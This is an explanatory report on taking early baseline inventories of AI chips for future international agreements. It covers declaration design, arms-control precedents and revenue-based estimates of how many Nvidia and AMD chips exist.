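# Establishing baseline inventories of AI compute while chip stocks can still be traced

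## What a baseline inventory is and why it might need to be taken early

A baseline inventory of AI compute is a record of all the AI chips in scope on one agreed date, with their holders and locations. It would give an agreement on AI its starting figure, since a limit on computing power means little until the parties know how much each already has. States could wait to count until a treaty is in force, but there are some arguments in the literature for counting while most AI chips still come from a handful of suppliers and leave a trail of sales, licence and customs records.

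### Why agreements count chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Training means using large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, and the biggest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. AI chips differ from gaming graphics cards largely in the speed of the links between chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used this difference to distinguish chips such as the H100 from consumer cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

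The number of chips someone has determines how fast they can train, so a rule about training is in practice also a rule about who has how many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. At half its rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit, while a cluster of 100,000 would need less than three hours.

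Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100. A hundred chips at half the H100's rate equal 50 H100e. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the world total at more than 15 million H100e. These figures are based on rated speeds, which chips may not reach in real work.

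Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons to count hardware, even though AI also depends on data and algorithms. Big clusters are detectable because they need large buildings and a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold a physical good from a buyer much more easily than an algorithm. Computing power is easy to measure. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of chip production. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise treats compute as something states can measure and verify.

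However, an inventory establishes only how much hardware there is to monitor, not what it is used for. Shavit points out that the same hardware can produce a beneficial model or a criminal one. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort could make this possible.

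### How a chip reaches its owner

Nvidia designs most AI chips, while Google, Amazon and some others design chips for their own data centres. A foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, prints the designs onto silicon wafers using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips.

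Packaging then joins the cut-out processor to stacks of fast memory, which three companies supply: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo mount the finished chips in machines, which go to data-centre operators directly or through distributors and resellers.

In 2023, Shavit thought the steps after the foundry were less concentrated, so he wanted secure transport between them. For the most capable chips, packaging now looks almost as concentrated as the foundry step. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging and that no alternative has comparable scale or yield.

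Counting the chips that leave a few plants is fairly easy. Tracing each chip to an owner is harder because it means going through many sellers, and after the first sale owners resell chips, rent them out, ship them abroad and scrap them. A legal transfer will normally leave some record, perhaps an invoice with serial numbers, an export licence or a customs entry. Smuggled chips disappear from these records, so Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates their number from indictments and press investigations.

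### Stock, flow and an error that stays

A stock is the chips that exist at a moment. A flow is the chips made, moved or retired over a period. One identity connects the two:

stock later = baseline + new chips − retired chips

Monitoring that begins today can supply the second and third terms on the right. It cannot supply the first.

Suppose the world holds 10 million chips on the cut-off date and the inventory finds only 9 million. From then on, inspectors record all of the 6 million chips that factories add over the next few years and all of the 1 million listed chips that owners retire.

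| Millions of chips | True stock | Recorded stock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After 6 million new chips | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| After 1 million retirements | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The gap stays at one million chips. Its share of the true stock falls from 10 per cent to just under 7 only because the stock grew, and nobody has found any of the missing chips. The gap will shrink only as those chips wear out or are discovered, and better tracking of new production does not bring about either.

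A small undercount in the baseline can become a large breach when an agreement requires deep cuts. Suppose a state holds 100,000 chips but declares 95,000, an error of 5 per cent, and promises to keep only 10,000. It destroys 85,000 under inspection and still has 15,000, which is 50 per cent over the limit. Overstatement is also a risk, because a holder that lists chips it does not have can later present undeclared chips as the ones it listed.

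Koopmanschap and Barten also divide the work of verification between existing chips and new ones. They reason that if controls on new chips succeed, the search for hidden capacity has to happen only once, when the agreement begins. Verification would then depend heavily on that one search, and they conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

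### Correct and complete

In the example above, all 9 million entries could be true. The inventory would then be correct but incomplete, because it leaves out some chips. Inspectors can test correctness by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. Completeness is harder to test, because unlisted chips could be anywhere the inspectors have not looked.

The same difference has already appeared in nuclear inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. But the safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared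 ones, most of which the agency learned about from intelligence services. Each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, but Iraq came close enough that governments greatly strengthened the rules.

Baker's comparison of AI chips with uranium points to one difference that makes chips harder to track and one that makes them easier. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and AI chips leave no obvious equivalent. But chip production is far more concentrated than the sources and processing of uranium. The natural test of whether a chip inventory is complete is therefore to start with all the chips factories have made, then subtract those that owners have retired and those that holders declare. The remainder is the unaccounted-for stock, which includes honest mistakes and unrecorded scrap as well as hidden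 chips. The test's accuracy depends on the records of production, sale and scrapping.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from two 2023 papers, one by Shavit and one by Baker, written alongside each other. Shavit proposed a chip-owner directory. An international consortium would monitor production at the foundries, and whoever last held a wafer or chip would be responsible if it went missing. On final sale, the directory would record the chip's unique number and its owner's name. The directory was meant to rule out secret stockpiles, so that a random sample from it would be a sample of all the chips a party owned.

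In an appendix, Baker worked out what states would have to report: the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of all cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. Baker meant this to show that such accounts could work, and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion.

The proposal spread quickly. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk explained a chip registry to general readers and noted that manufacturers already put hard-to-remove numbers on their chips. According to eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues included a proposal for a regularly audited international registry, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* argued that a register would help enforce existing export controls at once and lay the groundwork for later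 rules, which would make it useful before any treaty.

Later treaty proposals would make reporting mandatory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would have chipmakers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

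The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most specific about the opening count. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100e, giving location, type, quantity and available serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. To check that nothing is missing, authorities would collect several years of past sales records from chip and server makers. Scher and colleagues also recommend that governments begin tracking chips now, and that intelligence gathering and voluntary disclosure establish a baseline of confidence before the treaty starts.

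### The argument for counting early

These works mostly discuss registers in general, or the count that follows a treaty. None of them sets out the case for an early baseline as a single argument, but its parts are all there. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A few companies now control the production of nearly all advanced AI chips, so an outsider can work out roughly how many exist.
2. Those companies, their customers and several governments now hold records that connect most chips to an owner.
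3. Supply will probably spread to more producers, and the records will become patchier.
4. After that, nobody will be able to recover a missing baseline in full.

If all four hold, anyone who expects to need a baseline should take it soon, or at least secure the records needed to establish one later.

The claim that supply is concentrated is the best supported of these, for the reasons already given. The claim about records is mostly right. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, using only public information. But some chips have been hard to trace for years. Shavit warned in 2023 that firms had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Shavit also expected those older chips to matter less as newer ones outperformed them.

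Researchers disagree about whether chip supply will spread, and how soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip registries and supply-chain monitoring depend on a concentration of manufacturing that may not last, and points to China's investment in its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues also expect delay to loosen the bottlenecks in supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

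Both views may be right, because a few companies can continue to dominate world production while American sales and licence records cover less of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. An inventory needs access to the producers' records, and having few producers is only one of the things that make access likely.

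Ansari's deadline is also less of a problem for an inventory, which needs no new hardware, than for the paper's main subject, meters built into chips. Those meters would take years to develop and years more to spread, and might miss the window altogether.

The claim that a missing baseline can't be fully recovered has been tested the least. States can always hold a late stocktake by asking every holder what it has, but by then they may lack an independent total to check the answers against, because that total depends on years of old production, sale and scrapping records. Without it, inspectors could still show that declarations were correct, but would struggle to show that they were complete. The closest evidence on how much of this information survives comes from nuclear archaeology, which tries to work out past production of bomb material from physical traces and old records. The loss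 of accuracy from a given delay has to be calculated.

There are two main objections to taking a baseline inventory now. First, the stock of AI chips is growing so fast that an early baseline may soon cover only a small, ageing part of it. Second, no agreement that would use the baseline exists yet, and neither does the political will to conclude one, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own draft.

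## Deciding what a declaration must contain

A baseline inventory starts from declarations, in which firms or states formally list the AI chips they hold. Even truthful declarations can give figures that can't be added together, because one holder counted chips and another counted computing power, or because both listed the same rented machines. The form's designers therefore have to decide in advance which chips are in scope, how small a holding can go unlisted, what date the figures describe, what unit they use and what goes into each entry.

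The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and Baker's 2023 appendix address much of what a declaration must contain. Two arms treaties also show how much detail states have been willing to disclose: START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997.

### Which chips are in scope

Baker's reporting rules cover cutting-edge chips specialised for AI, but Baker leaves open exactly which chips qualify. Scher and colleagues include chips designed mainly for AI and any other hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for it. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest, so they rely on the total capacity of a group of chips. A group is in scope if it is above a certain size and its owner could use it to train or run AI.

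Another option is to borrow the definition in US export controls, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) does. That definition depends on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centres. But chipmakers can design around such a rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded to the October 2022 limits by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower network links. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,500 of them before the United States tightened the rule a year later.

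A baseline is less exposed to this problem, because nobody can redesign a chip that already exists on the cut-off date. The form can therefore list every relevant model by name, and only chips produced later need a general performance rule.

It is harder to decide whether declarations should cover gaming graphics cards (GPUs). Scher and Thiergart worry that someone could pool large numbers of them for training, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled hardware, and that monitoring consumer cards would intrude on people's privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large pool. A capacity test is a workable solution because it would cover a warehouse full of gaming cards without covering a single card in someone's home.

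Scher and Thiergart also argue for tracking chips rather than data centres. More than 80 per cent of data-centre power is used for work other than AI, so a list of all large data centres would include many sites with no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks.

### The smallest holding that counts

Scher and colleagues would require a declaration for any cluster that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore have to be declared, while two fall exactly on the limit and would not.

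They chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which their draft begins to require monitoring of training runs. They also chose it because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to report anything. A lower threshold would protect better but would be harder to enforce. They judge that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding sites may become quite difficult below 100. The 16-chip threshold is therefore already too low for inspectors to enforce reliably.

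Baker sets no reporting threshold. A rough calculation of inspection costs in the same paper assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, but using that range as a threshold would be a mistake because small holdings can combine. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, training one model together. Each data centre would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide it. All 20 sites could lawfully stay off the list if the threshold were 10,000 chips, whereas a threshold of 16 would mean spreading the same 100,000 chips across 6,250 sites to keep them off it.

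Training methods also improve. Scher and colleagues estimate the gain at about threefold a year, so a training job that needs 16 H100s today would need between five and six next year and fewer than two the year after. This is a good reason to set a low limit in an early inventory. Parties to a later agreement can ignore small entries, but they cannot easily recover entries that the inventory never required.

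A low limit creates more paperwork, but the Chemical Weapons Convention sensibly limits the burden by setting a higher threshold for inspections than for declarations. Chemical plants must report once they handle more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne of a listed chemical, depending on the chemical, according to the convention text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors may visit only at ten times those amounts, according to the UK government's guidance for British firms, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A chip agreement could likewise require a declaration above 16 H100e and reserve routine inspections for sites above 160.

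Scher and colleagues also consider staggered deadlines, with sites above 100,000 H100e declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They note that this would give owners of smaller sites longer to hide chips. Owners might also split a large holding into many small ones. The draft forbids this, but applying the limit to everything a firm owns would be simpler. A firm with 15 H100s in each of 100 offices would then have to declare all 1,500.

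### The cut-off date

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a 120-day deadline but no common date for the figures to describe. Suppose one firm sells 5,000 chips to another on day 60. If the seller's figures describe day 30 and the buyer's describe day 100, both firms list the chips. If those dates are swapped, neither firm lists them. A single cut-off date prevents both errors, while serial numbers would expose only the double entry.

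START's declarations used a fixed reference date. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, a commentary on the treaty's data exchange, the two sides agreed in late 1990 to describe their forces as of 1 September that year. This left time to study each other's figures before they signed in July 1991. Because the date had already passed, neither side could rearrange its weapons to suit the count. They applied the date strictly, so the Soviet list includes 12 launchers on a submarine that the Soviet Union had eliminated by the time of signing.

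The two governments exchanged START's baseline data about four years before the treaty took legal effect in 1994. This is encouraging for an early chip count, but they were already deep in negotiations at the time of the exchange, and no AI treaty is anywhere near that stage. They also agreed that listing a figure did not mean accepting it, so each side could challenge the other's numbers later. An early chip inventory would need the same provision, because better evidence may turn up after the first declarations.

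A declaration can also cover past transfers. *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, requires states to report any chemical weapons they have transferred or received since 1946. For transfers before 1970, states need only give whatever information they still have and explain what is missing. The negotiators evidently expected records more than 20 years old to be incomplete, even records of weapons.

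### Chips, H100e or total processing performance

Besides plain chip counts and H100e, a declaration could use total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export rules, which Scher and colleagues define as:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing any chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its value in H100 equivalents (H100e), so the two units normally rank chips in the same order.

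Scher and colleagues define H100e by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI and ChinaTalk use 8-bit speed. The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits gets the same score under both definitions, but one that runs no faster at 8 bits scores about half as much under the 8-bit definition.

The choice between chips and H100e matters more, as ChinaTalk's estimates of four models that Chinese buyers have acquired show:

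| Model | Chips | H100e | Rank by chips | Rank by H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 2 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 | 3 | 3 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 4 | 4 |

The H20 drops from first place to second because each one is worth only 0.15 H100e. But it has very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at that job. Anyone who cares mainly about running models could reasonably count an H20 as one H100 or more. Counting it as one would put China's H20s at nearly seven times their H100e value.

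The 1,280-gigabyte memory limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues partly makes up for this. An owner could hold 106 H20s without declaring them if only computing capacity counted, but a standard H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit.

No single unit of compute suits every later rule, so declarations should give the model and number of chips, and a published table should supply the conversion to the unit each rule uses. Similarly, for weapons that mix two ingredients to make a poison, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare the quantity of each ingredient and the amount of poison the mixture would yield, calculated by a fixed method.

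### What each entry lists

Under both drafts, a declaration would cover what the chips are, where they are and how to identify each one. Scher and colleagues also want the register to show the interconnects, the links that let chips work together. These help show whether a site could train one large model or only run many small jobs. Baker would confine data-centre chips to production plants, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, with a time limit on journeys between them.

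Neither list includes the owner. A state reporting on its own territory may not need that field, but a baseline inventory does, because sales records name a buyer and someone will have to match those records to the declarations. The supplier and the date of purchase would help for the same reason.

The two arms treaties asked for at least as much detail:

| | START | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
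|---|---|---|---|
| Items listed | Missiles, launchers, heavy bombers, support equipment, bases | Chemicals, munitions, equipment, storage and production sites, past transfers | AI chips in clusters above 16 H100e |
| Detail | Number and type at each site, dimensions, photographs | Weight of each chemical; type, size and number of munitions | Type, quantity, serial numbers, interconnects |
| Location | Coordinates and site diagrams | Coordinates and maps showing each bunker | Location of each cluster |
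| First deadline | Before signature, then 30 days after entry into force | 30 days after entry into force | 120 days after entry into force |

START declarations could be very detailed. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* requires missile dimensions under two metres to be given to the nearest centimetre. It also requires black-and-white photographs with a measuring gauge in the frame. The annex bars each side from publishing the other's coordinates and site diagrams, a protection that data-centre owners would probably want too.

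Individual numbering was rarer, and START required it only for missiles on mobile launchers, which are easy to move and hard to count from above. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* defines the identifier as a non-repeating production number, much like a chip's serial number. START's successor, New START, extended identifiers to every missile and bomber, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty also allowed 45 days for the first exchange of databases, as Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security* reports.

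The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow seem long compared with these deadlines. Governments held their missiles in military custody, whereas private firms own most AI chips. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also gave states just 30 days to submit their first declarations for chemical plants, covering the previous three years. States could meet this deadline because they had known the rules since 1993, four years before the convention took effect. Firms that already keep a chip inventory would be similarly prepared.

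The way START's form marked empty entries is also worth copying. "NONE" meant that a side had no such item, a dash meant that the question did not apply, and a blank meant that the data did not yet exist but would follow. Without such codes, a reader cannot tell a true zero from an omission. Even the signed text swapped the American names of two Soviet bombers, so a form also needs a procedure for correcting honest mistakes.

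### Chips with more than one possible entry

A declaration should list each chip once, where it physically is on the cut-off date, and record anyone else with a claim on it in separate fields. This rule settles most cases where a chip has several plausible holders or no fixed place.

Chips in transit need an exception. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications*, START's rules for reporting changes, each side listed a mobile missile in transit by its destination. The same rule would work for chips. For later moves, START generally required a report within 48 hours of a missile's arrival, while Scher and colleagues want both approval and 14 days' notice before any transfer. Sender and receiver may also report different amounts for a cross-border shipment. According to the World Trade Organization, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to reduce such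 mismatches in 2008 by agreeing that "import" meant physical movement.

A form addressed to data centres would miss unsold chips in the warehouses of Nvidia, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster includes any large enough set of chips in one place, even if no one has switched them on. Whoever has custody of unsold chips should declare them.

Rented capacity can greatly change a national total. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China can use 2.8 million H100e, of which about 1 million is in data centres abroad, so counting by location rather than access would reduce China's total to about 1.8 million. If China and the host countries both listed the rented chips, the world total would include them twice. Recording the tenant in a separate field allows totals by location and by access without double counting. Only long leases are worth listing, since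 short rentals may change from day to day.

When chips are in one state and their owner is in another, the agreement must specify which state declares them. START let the United States list the submarines it operated from Holy Loch in Scotland under a base in South Carolina. That was tolerable for submarines, which satellites can generally monitor, but chips have no home base to be listed under. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. A state declares both what it owns and what is on its territory, and the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, from the convention's verification annex, makes the host state responsible for arranging with a foreign owner that the declaration is made. For chips, the host could make the main entry, and the owner's state could declare them if the host has not joined the agreement. Joint owners could name one of themselves to declare all the chips and state each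 partner's share.

Owners could hide working chips by declaring them retired. Scher and colleagues therefore count broken and surplus chips as functional until officials certify their destruction, and they forbid owners to salvage parts without permission. Baker suggests instead requiring owners to store retired chips long enough that they are obsolete before being scrapped. START likewise required regular reports on retired missiles for as long as they existed. These measures don't help with chips that owners scrapped before the cut-off date. Firms can only supply whatever disposal records they have for those chips, and any chips without records will be counted as unaccounted for.

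### A sample entry

Here is how these choices might look for an invented site with 20,000 chips:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 31 December 2026 |
| Site | Name, address, coordinates, site plan attached |
| Owner | Firm A (70 per cent) and Firm B (30 per cent); Firm A declares |
| Operator | Firm A |
| Long-term tenants | Firm C, based abroad, rents 6,000 H100s until June 2028 |
| Models | 16,000 Nvidia H100; 4,000 Nvidia A100 |
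| Condition | 18,900 installed, 500 spare, 400 in transit to the site, 200 broken |
| Serial numbers | 19,940 in an attached file; 60 unreadable, with rack positions |
| Interconnects | One network joins the H100 servers, another the A100 servers |
| Suppliers | Two server makers, with invoice numbers and dates |
| Destroyed since purchase | NONE |

An A100 counts as about 0.315 H100e, so the site has 16,000 + (4,000 × 0.315) = 17,260 H100e, or a TPP of about 273 million. The 200 broken chips stay in the count until someone certifies their destruction, and the 400 in transit appear in this declaration, not the supplier's. Firm C's home state can note the use of 6,000 H100s abroad, but this adds nothing to the world total. If a later agreement gives more weight to memory than speed, its officials can recalculate every figure from the list of models without asking Firm A again.

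## Counting how many AI chips have been made and sold

The most accurate independent total to check declarations against would come from the internal records of the few companies that make and sell AI chips. Those companies don't publish them, so today's totals are estimates from financial reports. These estimates give a fair idea of the size of the world's stock, but for one important family of Nvidia chips, the best public estimate is about 15 per cent below Nvidia's own figure.

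### Counting from the suppliers' own records

Several firms handle an AI chip before anyone sells it, and an inspector could work out a number of chips from the records of each:

| Record | Who holds it | How to get a number of chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Foundry | Wafers × dies per wafer × share that pass tests ÷ dies per chip | Failure rates differ by product |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share that pass tests | Different models can share a packaging line |
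| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Gigabytes delivered ÷ gigabytes per chip, less losses | Buyers stockpile memory |
| Shipment logs | Nvidia, AMD | Direct count by model and date | The seller writes them, and they omit unsold chips |

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Each chip in Blackwell, the generation Nvidia began selling in late 2024, has two. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers for such a chip, each wafer holds 60 dies, 70 per cent of the dies work, and 95 per cent of the assembled packages pass their final test. The foundry's customer ends up with:

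10,000 × 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95 = 199,500 chips

The foundry knows what share of its dies fail, but outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset puts the share of working dies at 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes. At those rates, the same 10,000 wafers could yield between 142,500 and 242,250 chips.

Packaging records avoid most of this problem because packaging starts with dies that already work. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of packages succeed in the mature version of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process.

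These records also date from different stages of a chip's production and sale. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes a wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before the sale, so anyone comparing the records has to shift them by these amounts. Chips still in production on the cut-off date need a separate line in the inventory, so that officials can add them later as new chips without counting them twice.

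### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset converts that revenue into a number of chips in three steps.

The starting point is what Nvidia earns from AI computing hardware. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking, and Epoch AI uses only the compute part:

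| Period | Nvidia's compute revenue |
|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $111.0 billion |

Software and cloud services bring in a little of this money, about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent of the total as hardware sales.

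Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give investors some figures. For example, they reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025 and said Blackwell made up nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI groups some similar models together, such as the H100 and H200 from the earlier Hopper generation, and leaves out the L40, a lesser data-centre chip, because little is known about its sales.

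The last step is to divide each model's revenue by its price, which is the hardest number to estimate. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and analysts' estimates of rack prices imply $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. But some of that money is networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the first main Blackwell model, the B200, and calls the width of this range "somewhat unprincipled".

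Take $10 billion of B200 revenue:

- at $42,000 a chip, $10 billion buys about 238,000 chips
- at $33,000 a chip, it buys about 303,000

A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the range is roughly 600,000 to 770,000 H100e. The estimate also depends on how sales are split by model. If $1 billion of this money came from H100s at $25,000 each, it would represent 40,000 chips, but Epoch AI would have counted about 27,000 B200s. It would therefore undercount the chips but overstate their computing power, recording about 68,000 H100e instead of 40,000.

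Epoch AI combines these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results shows the uncertainty. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives an estimate of 521,000 B200s, with a range of 444,000 to 609,000.

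Adding up more quarters doesn't necessarily make the total more reliable. If the assumed price is 10 per cent too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the next as well, so the errors accumulate.

### Testing the estimate against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the company's total shipments outside China through October. This is the best available test of the revenue method:

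| Millions of chips | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 | 4.0 | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 | 3.0 | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 | 7.0 | −2% |

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted each die as a separate processor. A declaration form that asked for "processors" without defining the term could double a holder's total in the same way.

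The combined figure looks very accurate only because an overcount of Hoppers offsets an undercount of Blackwells. In H100e, the estimate is about 10.7 million against 11.6 million, a shortfall of 7 per cent.

The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so its estimate was not fully independent of the figure it was tested against. The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test, and there the estimate was too low. Even if every quarter in Epoch AI's table were at the top of its 90 per cent range, the total would be 2.97 million Blackwells, slightly fewer than Nvidia reported.

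Rounding could explain part of the gap. If the true number were 5.5 million dies, that would make 2.75 million chips, which is within the range. Epoch AI doubts this because the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up.

Epoch AI may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but this would only partly explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. Moving about $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to 4 million but raise the Blackwell count only to about 2.77 million, so half of the gap would remain. Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were also fairly specific, which leaves limited room for an error of that size.

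The other possibility is that Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high. Its model uses the prices of chips sold in 72-chip systems, but chips sold in other forms cost less, and a weaker variant, the B100, costs even less. To explain the whole gap, the average Blackwell would have to sell for about $33,000, not the $39,000 the model implies. That is plausible because HSBC analysts estimate that the B200 costs $30,000 to $35,000 when sold with Nvidia's central processor. Overestimated prices are probably the larger cause of the gap, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

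Estimates of Hopper revenue also disagree. Huang put revenue from the 4 million chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. Server parts and rounding may explain some of the difference. Leaving out the L40 is unlikely to explain much, since one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

### AMD, where the revenue is less clear

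Epoch AI applies the same method to AMD's Instinct AI chips, but the data is poorer because AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre business, which also includes ordinary server processors. AMD did disclose that Instinct revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and exceeded $5 billion for that year. For 2025, Epoch AI has to estimate Instinct's share of data-centre revenue.

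In the second quarter of 2025, for example, AMD's data-centre revenue was $3.24 billion. Epoch AI puts Instinct's share at 25 to 40 per cent, or about $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. One of the main Instinct models at the time, the MI325X, sold for between $10,000 and $20,000. If every Instinct chip sold had been an MI325X, AMD could have shipped between 40,000 and 130,000 of them. The top of this range is more than three times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times in the Blackwell example. Epoch AI's middle estimates for that quarter, which allow for a mix of models, add up to about 77,000 chips.

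Special deals make average prices even less reliable. The supercomputer El Capitan used about 44,500 AMD chips, which Epoch AI estimates cost $6,000 to $7,500 each, roughly half the price of AMD's main AI chip at the time.

However, these errors have a limited effect on the world total because AMD's share of it is small. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 1 million H100e from the start of 2024 to September 2025. The Blackwells missing from the Nvidia estimate amount to about 1.2 million H100e. An inventory team with limited time should therefore resolve the Blackwell count first, even though the AMD estimate is less certain in percentage terms.

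### The world total and how fast it grows

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI's figure of more than 15 million H100e dates from 8 January 2026, when its data for Nvidia ended in October 2025. Epoch AI has since put the total through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold that year. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the total, and most of the rest is in-house chips, which have to be counted by other methods.

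On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *AI chips* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It puts growth in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, at roughly sixfold. An earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year covered the whole period since 2022, including that surge.

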